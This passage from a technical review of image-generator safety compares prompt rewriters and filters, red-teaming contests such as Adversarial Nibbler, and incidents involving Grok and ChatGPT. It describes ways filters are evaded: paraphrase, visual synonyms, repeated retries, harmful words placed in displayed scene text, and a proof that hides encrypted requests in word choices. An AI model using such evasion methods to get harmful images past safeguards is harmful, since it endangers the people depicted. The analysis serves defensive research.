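Jeon and colleagues measured the loss more directly. When their 3-billion-parameter model used three rounds instead of one, the share of flagged images fell from 18% to 13%, and the BLIP score fell about 9%, from 0.2329 to 0.2122. The larger model kept more of the original meaning, with a BLIP score of 0.2385 after three rounds, but 16% of its images were flagged. It also accepted pictures more readily, which probably explains both results.

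PromptSan can preserve detail by delaying its edit, because a diffusion model settles the broad composition first and adds fine detail later. When Xie and colleagues applied the edited embedding from the first of 100 generation steps, the pictures lost some texture and colour. Waiting 40 or more steps left some nudity in place. They chose to switch after 20 steps, so the first 20 follow the user's original prompt. A provider can do this only if it has access to the generator's internals.

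### The cost of checking

SPOT took an average of 0.38 seconds per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.58 seconds with SDXL, including image generation, on powerful data-centre hardware. Using the image judge throughout the search would have taken 1.93 and 2.51 seconds. The text-based estimates save time by focusing the slow checks on promising prompts. In a diagnostic test, 9 of the 10 prompts with the lowest estimated risk produced a picture that passed. SPOT needed 1.78 attempts on average, and 3.6% of prompts used up all their attempts.

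VALOR added between 0.575 and 2.54 seconds per prompt in its designers' tests, depending on the models. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that repeated drawing takes a lot of computation but do not give times. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, SPOT was 22% faster than VALOR and 61% faster than iterative refinement. PromptSan probably needs little computation, since its classifier has only about 1.1 million parameters, but Xie and colleagues published no timings either.

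DiSCO, from August 2026, uses far more computation on each difficult prompt. It changes the user's prompt only if the first picture fails a check. It then adds an ending of 12 short pieces of text, choosing them one at a time by generating a rough picture for each candidate. The search favours pictures that resemble 25 safe examples and differ from 25 unsafe ones, all labelled by people. A single rewrite requires 180 rough pictures. Averaged over eight systems and four sets of adversarial prompts, the share of prompts that led to nudity fell from 32.9% to 18.8%, so more than half of the successful attacks still worked. However, the method doesn't need access to the generator's internals, and it can run on top of other safety measures.

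### Graders that resemble the checker

A rewriter trained to pass a particular classifier will tend to score well when the same classifier is used to evaluate it. Jeon and colleagues used Q16 for both training and evaluation. They recognised the problem and repeated the evaluation with another image classifier, MHSC. The table shows the share of images from 300 I2P prompts that each classifier flagged.

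| Grader | No rewriting | POSI | Iterative refinement, one round | Iterative refinement, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 and NudeNet | 49% | 24% | 18% | 13% |
| MHSC | 25% | 13% | 14% | 11% |

Rewriting still cut the share of flagged images by more than half, but the advantage over POSI shrank from 11 percentage points to 2. With one round, iterative refinement did slightly worse than POSI. Checking the generated image may therefore help much less than the main results suggest.

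The other methods have this problem to different degrees. Zhao and colleagues calculated VALOR's share of safe images with the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, but VALOR's pipeline also includes a safety checker, and they do not make clear whether the two are different. SPOT's image judge is separate from Q16 and NudeNet, which makes its results more convincing. DiSCO's labelled examples are independent of NudeNet, but DiSCO uses NudeNet both to select the pictures that need a rewrite and to grade the results. A nude picture that NudeNet misses at the start counts as safe both before and after.

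Even an independent grader can overstate how much a rewriter improves safety. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) notes that Q16 is conservative and may flag borderline safe images. If a rewriter turns every gloomy scene into a cheerful one, it removes these false alarms along with the real violations, and both count as safety gains. Human raters could distinguish the false alarms from the real violations and judge whether the new image was still useful.

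### Users who adapt to the rewriter

Lee and colleagues tested SPOT with four existing methods for producing adversarial prompts, and the share of flagged images rose from 4% to at most 6%. However, these methods were designed to defeat other systems and were not adapted to SPOT's rewriter or image judge. VALOR's tests also relied on existing attacks.

A more demanding test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, as Qi and colleagues did with SafeGuider. They found that changes that helped a prompt get past the filter also made it less effective at producing the forbidden image. The published tests of SPOT, VALOR, iterative refinement and PromptSan include nothing comparable. Rewriting is also much less effective when the harmful content is text that the model has to draw, according to *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026).

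A user can also try again, since the rewriter and the generator both involve chance, and can use each picture to adjust the next prompt. If a prompt had a 4% chance of producing a violating image and each attempt were independent, 25 attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The published rates count one result per prompt, so they don't measure how often a persistent user would get a violating image.

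## Paraphrase: the same picture in other words

A paraphrase of a prompt is a different wording that leads to the same picture. Most people who paraphrase are just describing things in their own way, not trying to get around a filter.

The number of possible wordings grows quickly with the number of parts in a prompt. The prompt about an orange cat dancing to calypso music has roughly five parts: the animal, its colour, what it is doing, the music and the phrase that joins them. If each part has four acceptable wordings, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 versions of the prompt, and most of them would produce much the same image. A prompt with ten such parts has 4¹⁰, or about a million, versions. Both counts are too low because they leave out changes in word order and completely different ways of describing the scene.

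Perhaps only one part of a prompt makes it harmful. A blocklist with three of the four wordings for that part would still miss a quarter of the versions, about 260,000 of the million. The provider has to cover every wording, because a user can get past the blocklist with any one that is missing.

A prompt classifier generalises from examples, which works well for close paraphrases. Synonyms lower Latent Guard's accuracy by only 4 percentage points. But training corrects the classifier's mistakes only on wordings in the training data. A visual synonym, for instance, has the embedding of the harmless thing it names, so it may be far from every harmful example even though the picture looks the same. Adding examples helps less if one language model wrote them all in a similar style.

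### Verdicts that change with the wording

Even an ordinary rewording can reverse a classifier's verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models, language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded texts without changing their meaning and counted how often the verdict flipped. They grouped the results by the model's confidence, treating scores between 0.25 and 0.75 as ambiguous.

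| Guard model | Flipped: confidently unsafe | Flipped: ambiguous | Flipped: confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
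| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous group are expected, since a small change in the score can move it across the threshold. Flips among texts that the model had confidently classified as unsafe are more worrying. A larger model did better on those texts in two of the three model families and worse in the third. Rewording a text that the model had confidently classified as safe hardly ever changed the result to unsafe, so people who rephrase a harmless request are unlikely to have it flagged.

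Some of the percentages look like ratios of small whole numbers (35.7% is 5 in 14, for example), so the figures for unsafe texts may be based on only a few dozen cases. Some flips may also have corrected false alarms. These models check text in general, so results on image prompts alone could be better or worse.

### Different models, different interpretations

The classifier, the rewriter and the text encoder can each interpret a prompt differently because their training data and purposes differ. For example, if the rewriter takes an ambiguous phrase in its innocent sense, it may keep a word that the encoder associates with the other sense.

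Kim and colleagues tested both the filters and the image generator on the same requests written in five English dialects. The generator's behaviour barely changed across dialects, but the filters' verdicts changed. Latent Guard caught 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts in African American English than in standard American English, and about 3 points fewer in Indian English. Its verdicts varied even though it works on embeddings from the kind of encoder that image models use.

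Kim and colleagues also tested two safety methods that act later. PromptGuard, which adds a trained safety signal to the prompt's embedding, altered too many harmless pictures when the request was in dialect. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture away from harmful content while the model is drawing it, was much less affected by dialect. The problem therefore seems to start when the text is processed.

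*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that safeguards tend to be weaker in languages with little training data.

### What people find

Automated tests usually vary the wording in a few fixed ways. People are less predictable, and several projects have collected their prompts. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, a public contest of the same name to find prompts that seem innocent but produce harmful pictures.

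The first round ran from July to October 2023. A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made which. Anyone who found a harmful picture could submit it with the prompt and explain what was wrong. Five professional raters then judged the safety of the prompt and the picture. 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt-picture pairs.

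Participants said they used no particular attack method for half of the submissions. That was partly the aim of the contest, but it also suggests that people can get harmful pictures without special skill.

The researchers then ran their own safety classifiers, five for text and seven for images, on the submissions. In 32.8% of all cases, the raters considered the prompt unsafe but the text classifiers let it through. The table gives recall and false-positive rates calculated from the published results, treating the raters' majority verdict as correct.

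| | Text classifiers on the prompt | Image classifiers on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases caught | 31% | 86% |
| Safe cases flagged by mistake | 16% | 13% |

The text classifiers did worst on coded language, visual synonyms, and prompts that targeted people's sexual orientation. The raters also judged the picture unsafe for 86.7% of the unsafe prompts that these classifiers missed. The image classifiers did much better on the same submissions, because different wordings of a request leave similar evidence in the picture.

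These rates describe hard cases, not normal traffic, because participants submitted a prompt only after it had produced a picture they considered harmful. The raters also found text harder to judge than pictures, and seeing the two together may have made some prompts look more suspicious. Even a classifier with better judgement of language would not have solved the whole problem, because 64.1% of the prompts that both the raters and the text classifiers considered safe came with an unsafe picture.

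The contest grew to four rounds and 6,105 prompts, of which 3,748 were different. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could turn such prompts into many more. They chose 1,000 of the prompts, balanced across four kinds of harm, and had four language models write 27,650 variations. Five image models then made more than 138,000 pictures from these. Depending on the automatic grader, between 12% and 36% of the pictures were unsafe, a rate comparable to that for the human prompts. Many of the variations changed the place or the people, so not all were strict paraphrases. But the experiment shows how easily one person's discovery can become dozens of working prompts, and a provider can use the same method to produce training examples for a filter.

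A larger human study, *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the contest had covered only a small part of what people might write. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. They used an interface like the contest's and encouraged students to write harmless-looking prompts in whatever language they preferred. At least 524 people submitted 26,139 harmful pairs, with more than 20,500 different prompts, only 83 of which had appeared in the contest. The overlap was small partly because the students wrote about local subjects, so they were often asking for different pictures and not just using different words. Even so, training a filter on the contest's prompts would have covered very little of the new collection.

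The study also provides a small test of paraphrase, comparing each prompt that mixed English with another language to a version entirely in English. The two versions received different verdicts from ShieldGemma for 3.7% of these prompts, and from Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, for 10.2%. Some prompts looked safer in English and others looked less safe.

### Repeated tries

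A person who fails once can reword the prompt and try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a well-protected system lets through 0.87% of attempts. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one violating image is 1 − 0.9913²⁰, or about 16%. It passes one half at the 80th attempt and reaches about 58% after 100.

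The Nibbler contest gives some idea of how persistent people are. The median participant tried 7 prompts, which at a success rate of 0.87% per prompt would mean a 6% chance of at least one success. The mean was 57 prompts, enough for a 39% chance. The mean is much higher because a few people tried a great many prompts. One tried about 7,161 and could expect about 62 successes at the same rate.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success if some prompts nearly always work and the rest never do. For example, if 87 prompts out of 10,000 succeeded every time and the others always failed, the average rate would still be 0.87%, but someone who repeated one randomly chosen prompt 100 times would have a 0.87% chance of success, not 58%. Several rewordings of one idea may also all fail for the same reason. Providers can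 also respond to a series of blocked requests by warning the user or suspending the account.

The formula underestimates users' chance of success if they learn from their failures. A picture close to what they wanted shows them that only a small change is needed, and an error message may reveal which word caused the problem. People also share what they find, as 4chan users did with Microsoft's image tool in 2024. Once a working prompt is public, the next person's chance of success on the first attempt may be far above 0.87%.

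The total number of violating images matters to a provider, as well as each user's chance of getting one. At an average success rate of 0.87%, 100,000 attempts produce about 870, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Words the user wants in the picture

Rewriting is supposed to help with paraphrase by replacing the user's wording with the provider's. It can't easily replace words the user wants to appear in the picture, such as the text on a poster or shop sign.

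*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* found that words meant to be displayed in an image often affect the rest of the picture. They are part of the prompt, so the image model processes their meaning along with their spelling. For example, a sign that mentions a suitcase may lead the model to draw a suitcase near the sign. The researchers call this semantic leakage.

To measure it, they chose 60 harmless goals, such as adding a dog or giving the scene a watercolour style, and described each goal only in the text that the model was asked to display in the picture. They made six pictures per goal with each model, covered that text, and had another model judge whether the goal had appeared in the rest of the picture. With OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano-Banana-2, 59 of the 60 goals appeared in at least one of the six pictures. With four open models, the count ranged from 43 to 57.

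Good spelling did not prevent leakage. The two commercial models usually drew the requested words correctly and still added what the words described.

The researchers tested whether rewriting stops harmful content from leaking in this way. They had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, rewrite 120 prompts from each of five collections of direct harmful requests, plus 120 prompts that put the harmful content in the text to be displayed in the image. Two text classifiers checked the prompts before and after rewriting, and a prompt counted as unsafe if either flagged it. Four open image models then generated images from the rewritten prompts.

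| Prompts | Text unsafe before rewriting | Text unsafe after rewriting | Images unsafe after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-56K, implicit wording | 100% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| NSFW-56K, explicit wording | 100% | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| 4chan | 100% | 20.8% | 28.8% |
| I2P, sexual | 100% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| I2P, disturbing, violent or illegal | 100% | 42.5% | 35.4% |
| Average of the direct requests | 100% | 42.7% | 34.5% |
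| Harmful content in the displayed words | 98.3% | 87.5% | 52.5% |

Rewriting cut the share of unsafe texts by 57 percentage points for direct requests but by only 11 points for displayed words. The instructions told GPT-5.4 to preserve the objects, actions, style and other details of the request, and did not mention safety. The large drop for direct requests therefore probably occurred because GPT-5.4 softened them without being asked to. For the 4chan prompts, the share of unsafe images was higher than the share of unsafe texts, so the pictures may have changed less than the language. However, the gap is small, and the graders for text and images apply different standards.

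The comparison is also limited because the researchers did not publish the share of unsafe images without rewriting, so the table can't show how much rewriting reduced that share. They used an automated agent to develop and refine the prompts with displayed words, which may have made them harder to defend against than prompts from existing collections. A rewriter with explicit safety instructions might have done better on both kinds of prompt.

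A rewriter would still face a conflict over words meant to appear in the image. If a user asks for a sentence on a poster, changing the sentence means failing at the task, so a language model designed to be useful will tend to copy it exactly, even if it would have softened the same words elsewhere in the prompt. Grim words can also be innocent, as on the cover of a crime novel or a warning sign in a factory. A provider that wants to avoid the risk can have the rewriter change the words or refuse the request, but either would frustrate some harmless users.

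The proposed remedy works inside the image model instead. In FLUX-2-dev, an open diffusion model, the researchers saw that the scene formed before the letters became legible. They identified the parts of the embedding that carried most of the displayed text's meaning and suppressed them for the first 20 drawing steps, then restored them so the model could form the letters. With this change, the share of cases in which harmful content leaked fell from 97.5% to 65.0%.

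The method also made the writing a little less accurate. On one set of harmless prompts, the share of requested words that appeared correctly fell from 98.5% to 95.0%. On another set, where prompts often called for several pieces of text, it fell from 93.7% to 86.7%. The researchers call the method preliminary. They tried it on only one model, and it requires access to the model's internals. For providers without such access, they suggest a rewriter that accounts for leakage.

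### A theoretical limit on prompt filters

Better training data may close many of the gaps that paraphrase opens. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether a filter could ever close them all. Their main theorem concerns language models. It states that for any program that writes a wide variety of harmless prompts, there can be a model, and a second program that writes harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart.

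The proof hides a harmful request in the choice between equivalent wordings:

1. A program that writes harmless prompts makes many random choices, such as whether to write "cat" or "kitten". Anyone who knows the program can work back from a finished prompt to the random numbers behind it.
2. The second program replaces those random numbers with an encrypted harmful request. Encrypted text looks like random numbers, so the finished prompt looks like any other harmless one.
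3. The key to the encryption is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time to complete and that extra processors cannot speed up.
4. The model recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A faster filter runs out of time before it can solve the puzzle, and without the solution it has nothing suspicious to detect.

The puzzle in the proof has the form

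solution = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two prime numbers, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without knowing the primes, the only known way to find the solution is to square r, take the remainder and repeat this t times. Someone who knows p and q can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77. The slow method starts with 2 and squares it ten times, taking the remainder after division by 77 each time, to get 16. The shortcut divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculates 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the puzzle's writer can still find the solution quickly, but everyone else has to use the slow method.

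The theorem depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. The filter must be much faster than the model, and it can learn from the model's answers but lacks full access to its internals. The model must also decode such messages. Ball and colleagues built such a model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a related theorem also covers much more powerful filters.

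Another of their theorems applies to filters that edit prompts, including rewriters. It builds on watermarks, which are hidden patterns that let a model's developer recognise its text even after someone has edited it. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, so can a hidden request, and a rewriter that makes only those edits can't reliably remove the request. The theorem doesn't cover rewriters that change the prompt more drastically, but they would probably also lose more of what honest users asked for.

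Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That warning is reasonable for an untrusted model, since no fast filter can work for every possible model, but it applies much less to the image generators now in use. The text encoder of an ordinary diffusion model does a fixed amount of calculation, and nobody has trained it to recover random choices or solve puzzles. A generator built into a chat model that reasons before drawing has more capacity for these tasks, but it would still have to learn to do them. The theorem also gives no error rates, so it can't be used to predict how often a real filter will miss a paraphrase.

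The assumption about speed fits some image filters well. Latent Guard takes about a millisecond, far less than generating an image. But a provider can also use a slower, more capable filter. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a trusted filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. This objection is weaker for image generators, because a language model that judges prompts very well may be unable to generate images.

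They prove a similar result for checks on a model's output, but it matters only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Nudity and blood are usually visible in the finished picture, however the user worded the request.

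## Context: harm that the words do not show

Context dependence is the reverse of paraphrase because the same words can be harmful or harmless, depending on something outside them, such as an uploaded photograph or the consent of the person in it. Training a filter on more wordings helps against paraphrase, but it cannot supply facts missing from the prompt.

### Five kinds of context

Some context comes from the prompt's other words. A picture of an open wound is ordinary in a first-aid manual but may be gratuitous elsewhere. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT, quoted in Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, forbid erotica and extreme gore but make exceptions where the context justifies them, as it may in science, history, news and art. A blocklist ignores the surrounding words, so it blocks many medical requests. A prompt classifier can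 consider the stated purpose, and a rewriter can act on it, for instance by asking for a labelled diagram instead of a photograph. Neither can verify the purpose, and anyone can claim that a picture is for a nursing course. Context may also be implied, like the historical settings that Google failed to allow for in Gemini.

Two harmless things can suggest something harmful when they appear together. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, give the example of a child and an arcade, which together can suggest underage gambling. A filter that reads the whole prompt has both words, but it must also predict how viewers will interpret the combination in the picture. A rewriter could remove the suggestion of gambling by making the machines clearly video games, if its language model detects the problem.

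Earlier turns in a conversation matter too. "Make it look like a photograph" is harmless after a cartoon of a cat but may break the policy after a cartoon of a wounded soldier. A filter that reads only the latest message can't tell these cases apart. Rewriting has an advantage here because the chat model that writes the final prompt has access to the whole conversation. If it describes the complete scene, including the soldier, a text filter placed after it can judge the full request.

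An uploaded photograph can supply the part of a request that the text leaves out. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that both interpret and generate pictures, includes an example with two uploads: a person bathing a puppy with pet shampoo, and a bottle of bleach. The user asks the model to replace the shampoo with the object in the second picture. Both uploads are safe and the text never mentions bleach, but the result shows somebody bathing a puppy in it. Neither a text filter nor a text-only rewriter can detect the danger. A rewriter that can interpret pictures could name the bleach in the new prompt, which would make the danger explicit in the text.

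Finally, some facts are in neither the text nor the pictures, so filters and rewriters can only guess at them. Suppose a user uploads a portrait and asks for an election poster with that person as the candidate. The request is fine if the person is standing for election and wants the poster, but not if the portrait shows a neighbour who knows nothing about it. Age is also hard to judge, since a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look alike.

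### The smallest error a text-only rule can make

Suppose a provider receives many copies of the same prompt, and a fraction q of them is harmful because of facts outside the text. A fixed rule that reads only the text has to treat every copy alike. If it allows them all, it is wrong about the harmful ones, a share of q. If it blocks them all, it is wrong about the harmless ones, a share of 1 − q. Therefore

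error ≥ the smaller of q and 1 − q

Blocking some copies at random does not help. If the rule blocks each copy with probability p, its expected error is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

This is a weighted average of the two earlier results, so it can't be lower than the smaller one. Real traffic contains many prompts, each with its own q. The minimum error across all of them is the average of their individual minimum errors, weighted by how often each prompt occurs.

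If 50 of 1,000 identical prompts are harmful, q is 0.05 and the minimum error is 5%, or 50 mistakes. A larger model or more training data would not reduce this minimum, because the 50 harmful prompts have the same text as the other 950.

| What the provider does with all 1,000 | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows them | 50 | 0 | 0 |
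| Blocks them | 0 | 950 | 0 |
| Rewrites them | 0, if rewriting removes the harm | 0 | 950 |

Rewriting turns 950 mistaken refusals into altered pictures. How much this helps depends on whether those pictures are still useful. For the election poster, the obvious safe rewrite replaces the person with a stranger, which no candidate would want.

Counting mistakes also treats them as equally serious. If fulfilling one harmful request is w times as bad as refusing one harmless request, blocking everything becomes the better choice when

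w > (1 − q) ÷ q

For q = 0.05, the threshold is 19. A provider might well consider a sexual image of someone who never agreed to it more than 19 times as bad as a refusal, and a slightly bloody cartoon far less than 19 times as bad. Rewriting lowers the threshold. If an altered picture is a fifth as bad as a refusal, 950 altered pictures are as bad as 190 refusals, so rewriting everything is better than allowing everything once w exceeds 190 ÷ 50, or 3.8.

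The limit depends on the information the rule uses, so more information can lower it. Suppose a check of uploaded photographs flags 60 of the 1,000 requests, 45 of them harmful. Blocking only those 60 would wrongly block 15 requests and miss 5 harmful ones, for a total of 20 errors instead of 50. If a cruder check flagged 200 requests, including the same 45, blocking them would produce 155 wrongful blocks and 5 misses. Those 160 errors are more than the 50 from allowing everything.

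### A benchmark of harmful combinations

Zhang, Liang and colleagues built the TwoHamsters benchmark to test combinations of harmless things. The name refers to hamsters, which are solitary and fight when housed together.

The researchers had a language model play people of different ages, faiths and occupations and suggest pairs of things that are safe separately but harmful in one picture. After expert review, they kept 51 pairs. The largest groups concern hate and discrimination (14 pairs) and violence (12). Another language model then wrote about 100,000 prompts. Automatic checks removed near-duplicates and prompts that did not produce the intended things, and three experts reviewed the rest. The final collection has about 20,000 prompts, including 5,851 that contain both things in a pair and 11,702 that contain only one.

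The test covered 13 image models. An automatic grader counted a picture as a violation only if both things appeared in it and it was unsafe. The table shows some of the results. Its last two columns are 100% minus the published defence rates.

| Model and task | Both things appeared | Violations, all requests | Violations when both things appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, from text | 48.6% | 41.5% | 85.3% |
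| SDXL, from text | 76.8% | 71.6% | 93.2% |
| FLUX.1, from text | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-Image-2, from text | 87.8% | 84.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-Image-2, merging two pictures | 86.5% | 66.8% | 77.2% |
| GPT-Image-2, editing one picture | 41.2% | 30.1% | 73.1% |

Newer models generally produced more violations because they follow instructions better. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a lower violation rate than FLUX.1 in the middle column mostly because it failed to draw both things in more than half of its pictures. When it did draw both, 85% of the results were violations. Failure to draw both things also explains much of GPT-Image-2's low rate for editing. Merging and editing led to violations in roughly three quarters of the cases where both things appeared, even though every uploaded picture was safe.

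FLUX.1's score is near-perfect partly because the researchers had used FLUX.1 to select the prompts, discarding those it drew badly. Some of the pairs are also open to interpretation. For example, most pictures of a child in an arcade have nothing to do with gambling. The three experts agreed substantially but not completely in their reviews.

Zhang and colleagues also tested eight safety filters on harmful combinations generated by FLUX.1 and a smaller set of safe pictures. They published recall, precision (the share of flags that were correct) and accuracy. The false-positive rates below are calculated from those three measures.

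| Filter | What it reads | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | The prompt | 83.1% | about 35% |
| Q16 | The picture | 52.9% | about 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | The picture | 46.9% | about 1% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | The picture | 0% | 0% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92.1% | about 35% |

Surprisingly, the best single filter was NSFW-T, which reads only text. The language model that wrote the prompts had instructions to bring out the harmful meaning through the interaction of the two things, so the wording may have contained more clues than an ordinary request would. NSFW-T also flagged about a third of the safe cases, which is too many for any product. Stable Diffusion's filter detected nothing, probably because it targets sexual content, which few of these pictures contain.

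Combining NSFW-T with Q16 raised recall to 92.1% but kept the text filter's false alarms. The combination did not examine how the words and the picture relate. Its recall is very close to that of two independent filters when either can flag a case (1 − 0.169 × 0.471 = 92.0%).

The researchers then trained two of the picture filters on harmful combinations. The recall of one, MultiHeaded, rose from 21.5% to 90.6% when the training and test sets contained the same pairs, but only to 68.3% on new pairs. About half of its flags on the new pairs were wrong, as calculated from the published scores. The other filter, PerspectiveVision, reached a recall of 84.9% on familiar pairs and 69.9% on new ones.

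Listing every dangerous pair of things is impractical. Ten thousand everyday things form about 50 million pairs, and a new meme can suddenly make a harmless pair offensive.

TwoHamsters did not include a language-model rewriter. Its closest equivalent was a negative prompt, which is extra text listing what the image model should leave out. On the ten pairs with the most prompts, the negative prompt cut SDXL's violation rate from 77.3% to 65.9%. It also lowered the share of pictures with the right contents on unrelated requests, from 88.5% to 71.8%. A rewriter might do less damage by changing one detail of the prompt, but it would first have to detect the harmful combination.

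### Grok and photographs of real people

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images. The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports on an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses.

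Grok's account on X could edit pictures from about April 2025. In July, xAI gave it a new model that was better at preserving a person's face. On December 23 and 24, the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. Within days, users were asking for sexualised versions of photographs of women and children, and Grok's account posted the results in public threads. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner took no position on the total. X said that by March 6 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada.

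Both companies blamed "adversarial users" who used seemingly innocuous terms to get round the safeguards. But the tool's design made elaborate wording unnecessary, because the photograph already showed the person's face and body and the text only had to describe a change. xAI said its safeguards included classifiers that looked for key words such as "child", but a user who uploads a photograph of a child doesn't need to type the word. The company also compared images with lists of known abuse material, but this can't identify an image that Grok has just made.

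Separately, neither company checked whether the people in the photographs had consented, and both argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. Even a perfect interpretation of the text and photograph would not have shown whether those people had consented. The companies could still have blocked all edits of this kind from the start, though this would have meant refusing the few people who wanted such pictures of themselves.

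xAI later did roughly that. It began investigating on December 28. On January 8, it stopped Grok's account on X from responding to requests for sexualised images of identifiable people and limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. It extended the block on those requests to the rest of Grok on January 14 and refined its classifiers. By June, xAI said it had also improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and of images of minors. It was testing a system that would take a prompt's context into account.

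It is hard to judge how well these changes worked. X reported that violations involving unwanted sexual content had fallen by about half, but it did not give the number before or after. xAI supplied no figures for the separate Grok app. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users stated in the prompt that the subjects had not consented, so missing context can't excuse those results.

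Canada's commissioner concluded on June 11, 2026, that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's personal information without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The commissioner accepted that verifying consent may be impractical on a large social network but did not excuse the companies, because they had chosen to build and release the tool. The commissioner also criticised their risk assessments, one of which rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. The companies disagreed with the findings and declined to suspend image generation, but accepted the other recommendations, including annual outside audits. The commissioner classed the complaint as well-founded and not yet resolved.

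Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12. In February it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case on October 14 to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent. It had made no finding on those duties by then.

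The European Commission's investigation was also still open at the start of December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X's three annual risk reports under the Act never assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week the article was published. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had.

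### Violent pictures that nobody specified

In June 2026, the BBC reported a different kind of failure in ChatGPT. Researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, had slightly altered a popular prompt for humorous pictures. The new version did not specify a subject, but ChatGPT responded with graphic violence and sexualised images. The BBC saw some of the results, including an image of a man with a severe head injury, and did not publish the prompt.

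Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, called the prompt "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction", so a text filter had little to detect. The request also did not depend on an uploaded photograph or a private fact. The harmful content came from details that the user left open and ChatGPT filled in.

OpenAI said it had added safeguards "against this type of prompt" after the BBC contacted it. Mindgard had first alerted the company in May and received only an automated reply. It found that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. Like a blocklist entry, a block on one innocent-looking instruction can be evaded by rewording.

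The report is good evidence that such failures occur, but not of how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and neither they nor the BBC published the number of attempts. Most people who send a vague prompt presumably get something harmless. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI evaluation expert whom the BBC consulted, gave a broader explanation: "Models do not understand intent. They do not understand context." That seems too strong for current systems, which often handle context correctly, though not reliably.

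Capital FM reported that ChatGPT gave one of the pictures the title "Grim crime scene aftermath", so some part of the system could describe the content in words. A check that reads the text ChatGPT produces while handling a request, as well as the user's own text, might have caught the picture. An output check doesn't need that text because the injuries are visible in the image, but OpenAI already had an output check and these pictures got past it.

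### Checks that read text, pictures and conversation together

The obvious response to all these problems is to give the check more information. OpenAI already does this in ChatGPT Images 2.5, which analyses uploaded photographs together with the requested edits.

A joint check has to learn that the harm comes from the combination. If all its harmful examples contain photographs of medicines, it may just learn to refuse photographs of medicines. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a way to avoid this for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The researchers pair each image with one question that is harmful only in combination with it and another that is harmless, then train the model to refuse the first and answer the second. To confirm that the harm lies in the combination, they have a "teacher" model check that the harmful question looks ordinary without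 the image, that the image shows what they think it shows, and that answering the question about that image would help someone do harm. The same approach could work for a check on photo editing, with a harmful and a harmless edit for each photograph.

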